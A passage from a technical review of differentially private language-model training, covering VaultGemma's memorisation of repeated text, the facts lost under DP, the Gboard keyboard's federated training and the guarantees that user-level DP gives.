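VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture. The difference may be only partly due to DP, since Gemma 2 2B is twice as large and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is closer to VaultGemma in size but was trained on different data. For continuations of 75 tokens, the rate was 4.3% for VaultGemma and 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B, so VaultGemma's advantage was larger for longer passages. With five attempts per passage, the rates for 50 tokens rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

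Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts about people's contact details. Two replies contained details of real people that the researchers could confirm online. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. The details were public, and the researchers did not give the same prompts to a non-private model for comparison.

### Why both results can be right

The two tests examined very different text. Even if VaultGemma reproduces 7.6% of heavily repeated passages, Google's sample could still easily have contained no reproduced passages if heavily repeated ones make up less than about 1/25,000 of the training text. That is plausible, because Diwan and colleagues selected their passages for being unusual.

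VaultGemma was trained on each sequence about four times, and the guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers all four. Copies of the same text elsewhere in the data are separate privacy units, each with its own ε of 2. Google created some of these copies deliberately by sampling documents from better sources more often, up to seven times in the worst case, though fewer than three times for most sources. Other copies presumably come from the web, where the same licence or press release can appear on thousands of pages.

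A rough calculation shows why the number of copies matters. Clipping limits a sequence's total contribution in any one direction to 4 over its four appearances. The noise in that direction adds up to about 0.614 · √100,000, or 194, over the whole run, so the contribution of a passage that occurs once is far smaller than the noise. About 50 copies are needed to match the noise, and 1,000 copies can exceed it twentyfold. More copies may be necessary in practice because a passage's gradients change direction as the model learns.

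The formula for one person with several records also works for groups of copies:

| Copies | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00013 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 24 | above 1, so no guarantee |

At seven copies, ε = 14 allows the probability of an output to grow by a factor of 1.2 million, which is no protection by the standards of membership inference. Che and colleagues show that multiplying ε by the number of copies overstates what the copies can reveal, but the correction quickly becomes negligible as copies increase. Under pure DP with ε = 2, the attacker's largest possible advantage (TPR − FPR) is 0.76 for one copy, 0.86 for two (rather than the 0.96 that ε = 4 would suggest), and above 0.999 for seven.

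Reproducing a whole passage is much harder than detecting its presence. The limit of e^ε times the attacker's baseline applies here too, and Che and colleagues prove that a nonzero δ only adds to it. The chance of success is at most δ + e^ε · κ, where the baseline κ is the chance of guessing the missing text without having seen the passage in training. For 50 random tokens, κ is practically zero, so the limit is practically δ. If no passage had more than seven copies and all of them were this unpredictable, VaultGemma should have reproduced at most 0.013% of them, or about two out of 14,460, but it reproduced 1,100.

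Some of the passages may have been easier to guess. With seven copies, the bound permits a success rate of 7.6% if κ is at least one in 16 million. A model that had never seen the passage would reach that κ if it predicted each of the 50 tokens with a probability of about 72%. Legal boilerplate and standard program code could be that predictable.

But predictability does not explain every case. One of the texts VaultGemma completed was a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters. The chance of guessing its second half is less than one in 10²³. The hash almost certainly appeared in VaultGemma's training data, and probably many more than seven times.

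For most of the other passages, nobody outside Google can tell whether they were in the training data, because Google has not published the corpus and Diwan and colleagues chose their passages from a different one, the Pile. Text that occurs many times in the Pile is likely to be common on the web too, but this doesn't confirm that Google used it. A model can also complete some passages without having trained on them, as *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argues. The 7.6% is therefore an upper estimate of how much of this test set VaultGemma had memorised.

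None of this violates the guarantee. According to Google's announcement, VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. DP treats repeated text the same way whether it is a famous quotation or someone's phone number at the end of several hundred emails.

### A controlled test of repetition

Noor and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about what was in the training data by planting the text themselves. They added email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning examples, between 1 and 50 times each, then tested whether the models would produce them. In one experiment, they used the same 50 items at every level of repetition, so that only the number of copies changed. Without DP, Gemma 2 2B reproduced none of the items after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after 50.

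Models varied widely in how many copies of an item they needed to memorise it. In the main experiment, which used different items for each number of copies, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of the items that occurred ten times, while Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of them. VaultGemma was the slowest to memorise, reproducing 6% of items at 20 copies and 46% at 50. Its private pretraining does not protect data that a developer adds later without DP, so it probably memorised more slowly because it learns less from the same examples.

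When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the four models with DP-SGD at ε = 5, they recovered none of the items in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 copies. The formula for groups gives no guarantee for 50 copies at this ε, so in practice DP-SGD can protect repeated text far better than the formula guarantees. Clipping without noise delayed memorisation in Llama but increased it in Gemma 3, from 62% to 83% at 50 copies.

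The private models also learned much less in general, as their accuracy on MNLI shows, so they could reveal little of their training data. Fine-tuning lasted only three passes with small batches, so 50 copies had far less influence relative to the noise than a widely copied web page can have in a run like VaultGemma's. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

Developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates before training, which brings the guarantee for a passage closer to the guarantee for a single sequence. For VaultGemma, this would have meant giving up the extra weight on better sources or finding another way to provide it. Exact matching also misses copies with small changes, and it doesn't help when many documents report the same private fact in different words.

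## Which knowledge private training loses

Differentially private training limits how much VaultGemma can learn from any single training sequence. This should stop the model from learning a phone number that appears in only one sequence, but the same limit applies to harmless facts, such as the symptoms of a rare disease. The missing knowledge may barely affect average loss, because common words make up most of any text.

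### Why accuracy can require memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that some of this loss is unavoidable. For example, the photographs used to train a program to recognise birds fall into many small subpopulations, such as one species seen from behind in foliage. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many of the rare ones will appear exactly once in a sample of n photographs. Some of these single examples are oddities that will rarely matter again. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, which together make up a sizeable part of any future test. One example isn't enough to tell an oddity from a useful case, so the most accurate program memorises both.

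Feldman measures how far a model has memorised an example's label by

Pr[correct label after training with the example] − Pr[correct label after training without it].

The cost of not learning the single examples is then

error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In one of Feldman's examples, there are 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and ten classes, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. A model that doesn't memorise them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

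DP limits this kind of memorisation in the same way as it limits an attacker's chance of guessing a missing detail. If p is the probability of the likeliest label given the rest of the data, Feldman proves that

average chance of the correct label ≤ e^ε · p + δ.

With ten equally likely labels, the limit is 27% at ε = 1 and disappears above ε = 2.3. Facts in text often have many more possible answers, so the limit can still matter at a larger ε. It weakens quickly, however, if several sequences repeat the fact.

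Experiments on images support the theory. Feldman cites later work with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing the memorised examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. Feldman also cites a study in which the images that only the non-private models got right were mostly unusual ones. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) analyses DP-SGD and concludes that its noise does more harm on long-tailed data. However, these results are about classification, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

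### Small groups lose the most accuracy

The theory also predicts that private training increases error more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers two groups with equally varied data, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. At ε of about 1.8, the unavoidable increase in error is 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found much larger differences in practice. They cut the number of 8s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500 and trained a classifier at ε = 6.2. Its accuracy on 8s was 77%, compared with 97% without DP. For 2s, where they kept all the examples, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%.

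Clipping and noise both contribute to this. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s. The model misclassifies 8s for longer than other digits, so their gradients are larger and clipping shrinks them more. Early in a run without clipping or noise, the average gradient had a length of 12 for 8s and below 3 for the other digits. The noise added after clipping is the same size for every digit, so it obscures more of the signal from the few 8s. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on 8s fell only to 93%. The small batches probably made the effect worse, since the noise-batch ratio was about seven times that of Yu and colleagues' run on film reviews.

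Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a small next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with and without differential privacy. Both versions predicted about 18% of words correctly, but the private one used a smaller vocabulary and was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. Average accuracy hardly changed because popular words account for most correct predictions.

Later studies of language models measured bias rather than missing knowledge. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, found that private fine-tuning can increase bias against protected groups, depending on both the dataset and ε. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports more gender, racial and religious bias after private fine-tuning and attributes it to gradients that converge at different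 rates for different groups. Balancing the data with altered copies of the training examples reduced the effect for gender.

### New facts in fine-tuning

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private training makes language models less factual. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose public training data ends in 2020, to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. They used 20,355 articles. The 124 articles about AI and 231 about science were new to GPT-J. The rest were randomly chosen and were probably in its training data. Many of the AI articles mention the same products and companies, so a private model could in principle learn about these from several documents.

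To score the results, another language model split each generated article into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average share of supported claims. A true claim counts as unsupported if it isn't in the real article.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP on older articles only | 30.3% | 52.6% |
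| Fine-tuned without DP on all articles | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 on all articles | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 on all articles | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, the model trained at ε = 8 scored slightly below the original GPT-J, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The model in the second row is a better baseline, because it learned how to write the articles but was trained on none of the new facts. Relative to that baseline, private training kept 47% of the improvement on AI topics at ε = 16 and 18% at ε = 8. On science topics, it kept between a quarter and a third. Private fine-tuning did not damage GPT-J's existing knowledge. On 250 older articles left out of the fine-tuning data, all the models scored between 29.5% and 30.6%.

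The loss of new facts is small in absolute terms, and its size depends on how it is measured. When Ramesh and colleagues compared the worst article on each topic, the gap at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for AI topics. When a different language model checked the claims about science, the gap between no privacy and ε = 8 was 1.7 points with fairly predictable word choices and disappeared with more random ones. The training runs also differed in batch size, which was 8 without privacy and 4,096 with it, so the non-private model received nearly 400 times as many updates. The need for large batches is itself a drawback of DP, but without a non-private run that also used them, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the noise.

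Perplexity, which measures how predictable the generated text is, did not reveal this loss. On many science topics, the articles written by the model trained at ε = 16 had lower perplexity than those of the non-private model but contained fewer supported claims. A fluent, generic article can be very predictable and still wrong. Private models may also write worse in other ways. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (Çano and Habernal, 2025) examined the length, grammar and vocabulary of text from five models fine-tuned at four levels of privacy. The private models in Ramesh and colleagues' study wrote slightly shorter articles too, but the score is the share of claims that are supported, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

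### What human readers found

Five graduate students in computer science checked claims about 30 AI topics, comparing the non-private model with the one trained at ε = 16. For half of the topics, both models had automatic scores of at least 50%, and for the other half, both scored below 50%.

| Human rating | High-scoring, no DP | High-scoring, ε = 16 | Low-scoring, no DP | Low-scoring, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
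| Correct | 51% | 43% | 18% | 17% |
| Supported by the real article | 54% | 32% | 19% | 9% |

The drop in supported claims on high-scoring topics is far larger than the four-point gap in the automatic scores, so the automatic checker may have been too lenient with the private model. The checker's agreement with the human raters was only weak to moderate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.48 to 0.49 for the non-private model's claims and 0.23 to 0.34 for the private model's. The human raters agreed with each other more, at 0.57 and 0.73. But 30 topics are too few to measure the true gap precisely.

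The private models sometimes gave false information about subjects they had failed to learn. When asked for an article on AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the models trained at ε = 8 and ε = 16 both described a shooter video game. The non-private model correctly described it as scientific software, but wrongly said that it generates molecular structures.

Ramesh and colleagues also counted the claims that each model repeated across several articles on the same topic. On science topics, the non-private model had 1.26 supported repeated claims for every unsupported one. The ratio was 0.88 for the model trained at ε = 8, and 0.89 for the model trained without DP on only older articles. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that DP systematically shifts a model towards false statements, but missing knowledge may be enough to explain the result, because the ratio was almost as low without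 DP. Fine-tuning had trained all of these models to write a confident article for any title, whether or not they had learned anything about the subject.

### Facts missing after private pretraining

The losses were larger when DP covered pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues tested VaultGemma, three non-private Gemma models and the largest GPT-2 on the same titles. The table leaves out the oldest Gemma model, whose scores were close to Gemma 2's.

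| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B, ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma is about 11 points behind Gemma 3 on science and level with GPT-2. GPT-2 is older than all of these science articles and its training data excluded Wikipedia, though it could have learned about many of the subjects elsewhere. VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles, so its score is surprisingly low. As with the standard benchmarks, part of the gap may have causes other than privacy.

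VaultGemma kept 64% of Gemma 3's lead over GPT-2 on AI topics, compared with 4% on science. This may be because AI topics appeared more often in the training data. Many web pages discuss ChatGPT, while few discuss follicular drug delivery, one of the science topics. GPT-2 also could not have learned about most of the AI products, which makes VaultGemma look better on AI topics. Ramesh and colleagues did not count how often each topic appeared in the training data, so the frequency explanation is untested.

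### Flatter predictions

A possible mechanism is that noise spreads the model's predictions over too many words. Ramesh and colleagues start from a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about models whose probabilities match the frequencies of facts in the world. Roughly,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many true facts the data missed. A well-calibrated model has to leave some probability for the missing facts, and some of that probability goes to false statements. A model can give false statements less probability only if it is miscalibrated in a helpful way, for example by being overconfident about facts it has seen. DP also causes miscalibration, but not in a way that favors true statements.

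They tested this with a bigram model, which counts how often each word follows another and picks the next word in proportion to those counts. They invented 25,000 statements linking a person, a food and a place, declared 2,000 of them true and drew 200 training examples from those. Duplicating some of the training examples ten times slightly reduced the share of generated statements that were false. Adding random noise to the count for every possible word pair, with negative results set to zero, steadily increased that share.

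A rough calculation shows why. Each of the 40 people has on average five real counts spread over 25 possible foods. At ε = 1, the noise adds an average of 1.5 to each empty count after negative values are removed. That makes about 37 false counts for every five real ones. Marginals of small medical tables have the same problem. But DP-SGD adds noise to gradients rather than counts, so the experiment only illustrates what might happen in a language model.

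GPT-J's predictions became flatter as ε decreased, with more words needed to cover 90% of the next word's probability. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also flattens predictions. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). With T = 2, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become 52%, 28% and 20%. The most likely word stays the most likely, so lowering the temperature undoes the effect. Noise in training can change which word is most likely, and lowering the temperature then makes the model more confident in the wrong word.

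The evidence that noise did this in GPT-J is weaker. Ramesh and colleagues compared the sets of likely words in the private and non-private models. The overlap, where 1 means identical sets, was about 0.71 on text from pretraining and 0.62 on the new articles. They take this to mean that noise preserved the order of words for old facts but not for new ones. However, the overlap does not measure the order of words within the sets. It would also be lower on the new articles if the non-private model had learned more from them than the private model did.

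Flattening may also matter when a model looks up facts in a collection of documents and DP protects its answers instead of its training. *PEARL*, a 2026 paper on this approach, found that conflict within the model's knowledge is associated with both false statements and leaks of personal information. Ramesh and colleagues cite it as evidence that protecting answers with DP increases false statements through a similar flattening.

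### How often a fact has to appear

Ramesh and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by training the smallest GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital or currency of a fictional country. They made 15 passes over the data, and each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

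Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions of a fact per pass, or 900 in all. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 repetitions per pass even at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts at smaller values of ε.

For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, the paper gives a threshold of 30 repetitions in one place and seven in another. Seven is probably right, because the paper also reports that the pretrained model learned at lower frequencies than the randomly initialised one.

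These thresholds don't carry over to large training runs. With batches of only 64 sentences, the noise-batch ratio at ε = 13 was about 0.011, roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. Each pass also covered only about 580 sentences, so a fact repeated 60 times made up about a tenth of the dataset, a far larger share than any fact has in a web corpus.

The model could have learned such a fact without violating the privacy guarantee. The fact's 900 appearances could add up to 900 clipping norms in one direction, while the noise in that direction would add up to only about 8 over the whole run at ε = 13. The noise probably prevented learning by disrupting the rest of the model, and larger batches would reduce that disruption. VaultGemma, trained at ε = 2, can answer some trivia questions and complete some heavily repeated passages, so a model can learn facts at an ε below 13.

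The value of ε alone does not determine how much a model memorises. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to the same (ε, δ) guarantee with different training settings and found large differences in memorisation. The number of repetitions a model needs to learn a fact therefore has to be measured for each kind of run.

The general pattern is more likely to hold at scale. Stronger noise requires more repetition, and a pretrained model needs less repetition than one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand hospital records may resemble the GPT-2 experiment more than VaultGemma's training, because a small dataset limits how much larger batches can reduce the noise.

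## Protecting a person instead of a record

Repetition helps a private model learn a fact, but it also weakens the protection of people who wrote many of the training texts. Tables usually have one row per person, which avoids this problem, but email collections often include many messages from the same person. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 240,173 Enron emails in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The median sender wrote two of them, the average was 13, and one sender wrote 5,049.

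### What a thousand emails do to ε

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on these emails with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per email, in 2,000 steps with an expected batch of 4,096. This requires a σ of about 4. The table shows the guarantee for everything one sender wrote. The middle column uses the general formula for groups of records. The last column is a rough calculation specific to DP-SGD, based on the approximation from Sander and colleagues.

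| Emails by one sender | General formula | DP-SGD, at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 1 |
| 2 | ε = 2, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | ε ≈ 2 |
| 13 | no guarantee | ε ≈ 16 |
| 100 | no guarantee | ε ≈ 270 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | ε ≈ 18,000 |

The general formula has to cover every possible algorithm. An accountant for DP-SGD can do better, because a batch rarely contains all of a sender's emails. If a person has k examples and the sampling rate is q, the number X in a batch follows a binomial distribution. With the clipping norm set to 1, the accountant compares

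N(0, σ²) with N(X, σ²), where X ~ Binomial(k, q),

over all the steps. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, prove that no smaller ε holds in general. For groups of up to ten examples, their ε grew almost in proportion to k, while the older method's grew exponentially.

Better accounting can't protect the sender with 1,000 emails. About 17 of those emails enter each batch, so they can shift the summed gradient by up to 17 clipping norms, four times the standard deviation of the noise, at each of the 2,000 steps.

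### Capping examples or clipping users

To guarantee privacy for each person rather than each record, a developer can cap how many examples each person contributes, then train with ordinary DP-SGD and enough noise to hide anyone who reaches the cap. Raising the cap keeps more data from prolific writers but adds noise for everyone, including people who wrote only one text.

The alternative is to sample people instead of examples. For each person in the batch, the developer averages the gradients of several of their examples, clips this average to norm C, and adds noise to the sum over people. Someone with 5,049 emails then has no more influence on a step than someone with one. The privacy accounting is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, with people in place of records.

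Averaging also reduces the noise if a person's texts are varied. Suppose someone has 16 gradients of length 1 that point in unrelated directions. Their average has a length of about 1/4, so the developer can set C to 1/4 and add a quarter of the noise without clipping anything. If all 16 point the same way, the average still has length 1, and the developer can't reduce the noise this way without clipping it.

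### Google's keyboard and federated learning

The largest use of per-person clipping has been in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Gboard trains small language models through federated learning. The server sends the current model to several thousand phones, each phone trains it briefly on text typed there, and the server averages the resulting parameter changes. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes this as a way to train models while the raw data stays on the phone.

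Federated training can reveal what a user typed even though the text stays on the phone. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the federated training of Gboard's next-word model. They accurately recovered the words a user had typed and could reconstruct their order. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of many phones' changes to the model, not any one phone's contribution. DP is still needed to limit what the finished model can reveal.

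DP-SGD does not fit this setting well because its small ε depends on random sampling. A phone can take part only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection, so the server can't pick phones uniformly at random. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which Peter Kairouz and colleagues introduced in 2021. DP-FTRL needs no random sampling because it makes better use of the noise.

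The model's parameters depend on the running total of the updates. With independent noise at every step, the total after 2,047 steps contains 2,047 noise draws, which together have a standard deviation of √2,047 · σ, or about 45σ. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to blocks of one, two, four, eight and more steps. To find the total after seven steps, the server adds the noisy sums for steps 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total contains three draws instead of seven, and the total after 2,047 steps contains 11.

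Each update can now belong to 11 blocks, so each draw has to be √11 times as large to give the same privacy. The noise in the total is then √11 · √11 · σ = 11σ, still only about a quarter of the 45σ from independent noise. The noise is correlated across steps because, when the server completes a larger block, its single draw replaces those of the smaller blocks inside it, which cancels some of the noise added earlier.

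The calculation assumes that a phone takes part only once. If it takes part more than once, the guarantee depends on how many times it does and how many training steps separate each time. Gboard enforces a gap with a timer on the phone, set to between two and six days for most models.

### What privacy cost the keyboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that Google trained this way and released to users. The models are recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Google pretrained them on public web text, then trained them with at least 6,500 phones per step and a noise multiplier of 7.

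The team states most guarantees as zCDP (zero-concentrated DP). An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if its Rényi DP parameter is at most ρα at every order α, so a single Gaussian release has ρ = 1/(2σ²). The table converts ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Accuracy is the share of predicted words that match what the user finally typed. The last column gives the change in accuracy from the previous model in live tests.

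| Next-word model | Estimated phones | ρ | ε | Previous model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany) | 3.2 million | 0.48 | 6.4 | word-sequence counts | +12.5% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 1.86 | 13.7 | word-sequence counts | +7.8% |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 0.35 | 5.4 | private network, ρ = 0.81 | +0.5% |
| English (US), secure aggregation | 15 million | 0.25 | 4.5 | non-private network | +0.15% |
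| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 0.45 | 6.2 | non-private network | +0.3% |

The large gains for German and European Portuguese come from replacing simple word counts with a neural network, so they are weak evidence about the effect of privacy. The comparisons for US English and Brazilian Portuguese are more useful because the previous models were neural networks trained without DP. Accuracy rose slightly in both, while US users picked the suggested words 0.3% less often and Brazilian users picked them 0.2% more often. DP evidently reduced performance very little here, though public pretraining may have hidden some of the loss if the older models lacked it.

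Gboard also uses language models to re-rank candidate words as people type. With seven such models, whose ε ranged from 5.1 to 9.6, users typed 0.3% to 0.8% faster and corrected 0.7% to 2% fewer words than with the previously deployed models. Xu and colleagues do not describe those earlier models for this task.

The number of users explains much of the variation in ε. Training the Portuguese model involved 830,000 phones, with 6,500 used per step, so the average gap between a phone's turns could be at most 128 steps. The shortest gap was 54 steps, and a phone could take part up to eight times. For the US model in the table, the shortest gap was 622 steps, and a phone could take part at most twice. A larger population also allows more phones per step. In tests on more than three languages, 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones with a multiplier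 of 7. The ratio of noise to phones is almost identical in both cases, so the larger group provides far more privacy with about the same accuracy.

All of these models have a lower ρ than the 2020 US census, for which Xu and colleagues give a value above 2.6. An ε of 4.5 to 13.7 is weak against the worst-case attacker, but it covers all the training data typed on a phone, while VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers 1,024 tokens. Gboard's privacy unit is the device, so someone who types on two phones has less protection. The guarantee does not cover the choice of training settings, and it relies on Google to add the noise correctly.

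### Letting outsiders check the noise

Google made DP a condition for releasing any new Gboard language model trained on user data, and Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) repeats this rule. Until recently, users could not check what Google's servers did. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new system that lets them check. Google Research announced the system on 2 October.

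The new system relies on trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a server's hardware that can prove which program they are running. It works as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program, including the part that adds the noise, in a public log.
2. The phone checks the log, encrypts its training text and uploads it.
3. A key service, itself in sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to the published program.
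4. The program trains the model and releases only results with noise. After a set period, often about a month, the keys expire.

The training text now leaves the phone, which the original form of federated learning was meant to avoid. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a broader definition of federated learning, based on users' control over their data and the programs that may process it. Users of the new system must trust the hardware instead of Google's promise, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security weaknesses.

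Collecting the text before training also improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because the program can space each phone's contributions evenly. In a 5,000-step run for an English model, a phone took part at most three times, at least 1,822 steps apart, compared with at most eight times, at least 561 steps apart, in the old system. To reach ρ = 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 and the old one needed 9.54. Both used a newer version of DP-FTRL that replaces the fixed blocks with a numerically optimised pattern of correlated noise.

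Google then tested an English model on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate of corrections stayed about the same as with the existing private model, while ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this lowers ε from about 7.5 to 4.1. Training took three weeks instead of two months. For a Japanese model, the new system gathered text from 17.8 million phones in six days, whereas the old system used 8.5 million in 38 days.

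The largest model trained this way so far has ten million parameters, about 1% of VaultGemma's size. Google's results therefore show that protecting a whole device can require little sacrifice when a small model has millions of users, but companies that fine-tune larger models usually have far fewer users.

### Larger models with fewer users

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 with LoRA on two datasets. For the Enron emails, the privacy unit was the sender (about 18,000 in total). BookSum contains summaries of about 180 books but doesn't list their authors, so the unit was the book. The table gives perplexity (lower is better). The bottom row uses ten texts per sender or book.

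| ε per sender or book | Enron, capped examples | Enron, clipped users | BookSum, capped examples | BookSum, clipped books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| Non-private | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

With clipping per sender, perplexity on Enron is 52% higher at ε = 8 than without privacy, and 79% higher at ε = 1. The difference between the two methods is small by comparison. On BookSum, raising ε from 0.5 to 8 barely helps, probably because the noise needed to hide any one of only 180 units obscures the rest, even with 9,600 summaries. Chua and colleagues did not train models with the same ε per email, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from protecting whole senders.

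Capping the number of emails per sender reduces quality even without noise. Keeping two emails per sender instead of ten raised non-private perplexity from 19.5 to 23.0. The best cap was five emails at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8. Keeping each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than choosing at random. With per-user clipping, the best approach was to join all of a person's texts and draw a random passage at each step, so that training could eventually use everything the person wrote.

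They also examined a method by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu that is optimal in theory and can add less noise when different users' gradients are close together. The method helps only if most of the gradients are within a tenth of the clipping norm of each other. In both datasets, they were about one clipping norm apart.

Charles and colleagues used a larger model and data from many more people. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter transformer on 136 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They also used 708,241 news articles, treating each of 8,759 web domains as a user. Before pretraining the model on web text, they removed near-copies of the fine-tuning data and all pages from the same sites. This partly answers Tramèr and colleagues' objection that public pretraining data may already contain the "private" test data, although programming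 questions and news are also common on other sites.

Fine-tuning improved on the pretrained model at every ε tested, from 1 upwards. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the loss with per-user clipping fell from about 3.5 to 3.3 (a perplexity of about 33 to 27) as the compute budget grew. Per-user clipping did at least as well as capping examples in every Stack Overflow setting, and its lead was largest at small ε and with a lot of compute. The main comparison was with the model before fine-tuning, so it shows that private training was worthwhile, but not how much privacy reduced accuracy.

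The news results are less convincing. There were so few domains that Charles and colleagues calculated ε as if there were ten times as many, which makes the real guarantee for those training runs weaker than the stated one. Like Chua and colleagues, they also shuffled the data but used the accounting for Poisson sampling, and they warn against doing this when reporting guarantees for sensitive data.

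They advise setting the cap at the median number of examples per user, which was about 128 posts on Stack Overflow and 16 articles per news domain. With clipping per user, extra compute should first go into more users per batch, up to about 512 on Stack Overflow, and only then into more examples from each. Earlier federated experiments on the same data used 1,000 users with 256 examples each. For about the same compute, 4,096 users with 64 examples each gave a lower loss.

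In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, an account of this work, Ganesh and Charles (2025) note that the extra noise needed to protect whole users becomes a bigger problem as models grow. They chose fine-tuning partly because full private training might be impractical. Zhao and colleagues still cited these two 2024 studies in October 2026, and no comparable results for models with billions of parameters seem to have appeared.

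### When other people write about you

Even a guarantee that covers everything a person writes does not protect what others write about them. Forwarded emails pose a small version of this problem because they contain someone else's words and so belong to two people. Chua and colleagues removed them to keep the accounting simple.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that the mismatch is more basic, because DP needs a dataset with clear boundaries between units, which private information in language lacks. Privacy is also a social norm that depends on context. For example, a patient may want a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a colleague but not with an employer. The researchers conclude that existing methods, including DP, cannot guarantee a general and meaningful form of privacy for language models.

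Suppose Anna tells three friends that she is ill, and each mentions it in a message typed on their own phone. Her phone may hold nothing about it. Under the guarantee for the US English keyboard in the table above, ε is 4.5 for each phone but about 15 for the three together. If ten friends mention it, ε is about 70. Making the unit larger does not solve this, because nobody can list in advance everyone who might write about Anna. A unit large enough to include them all could cover much of the dataset, and then the model could learn almost nothing.

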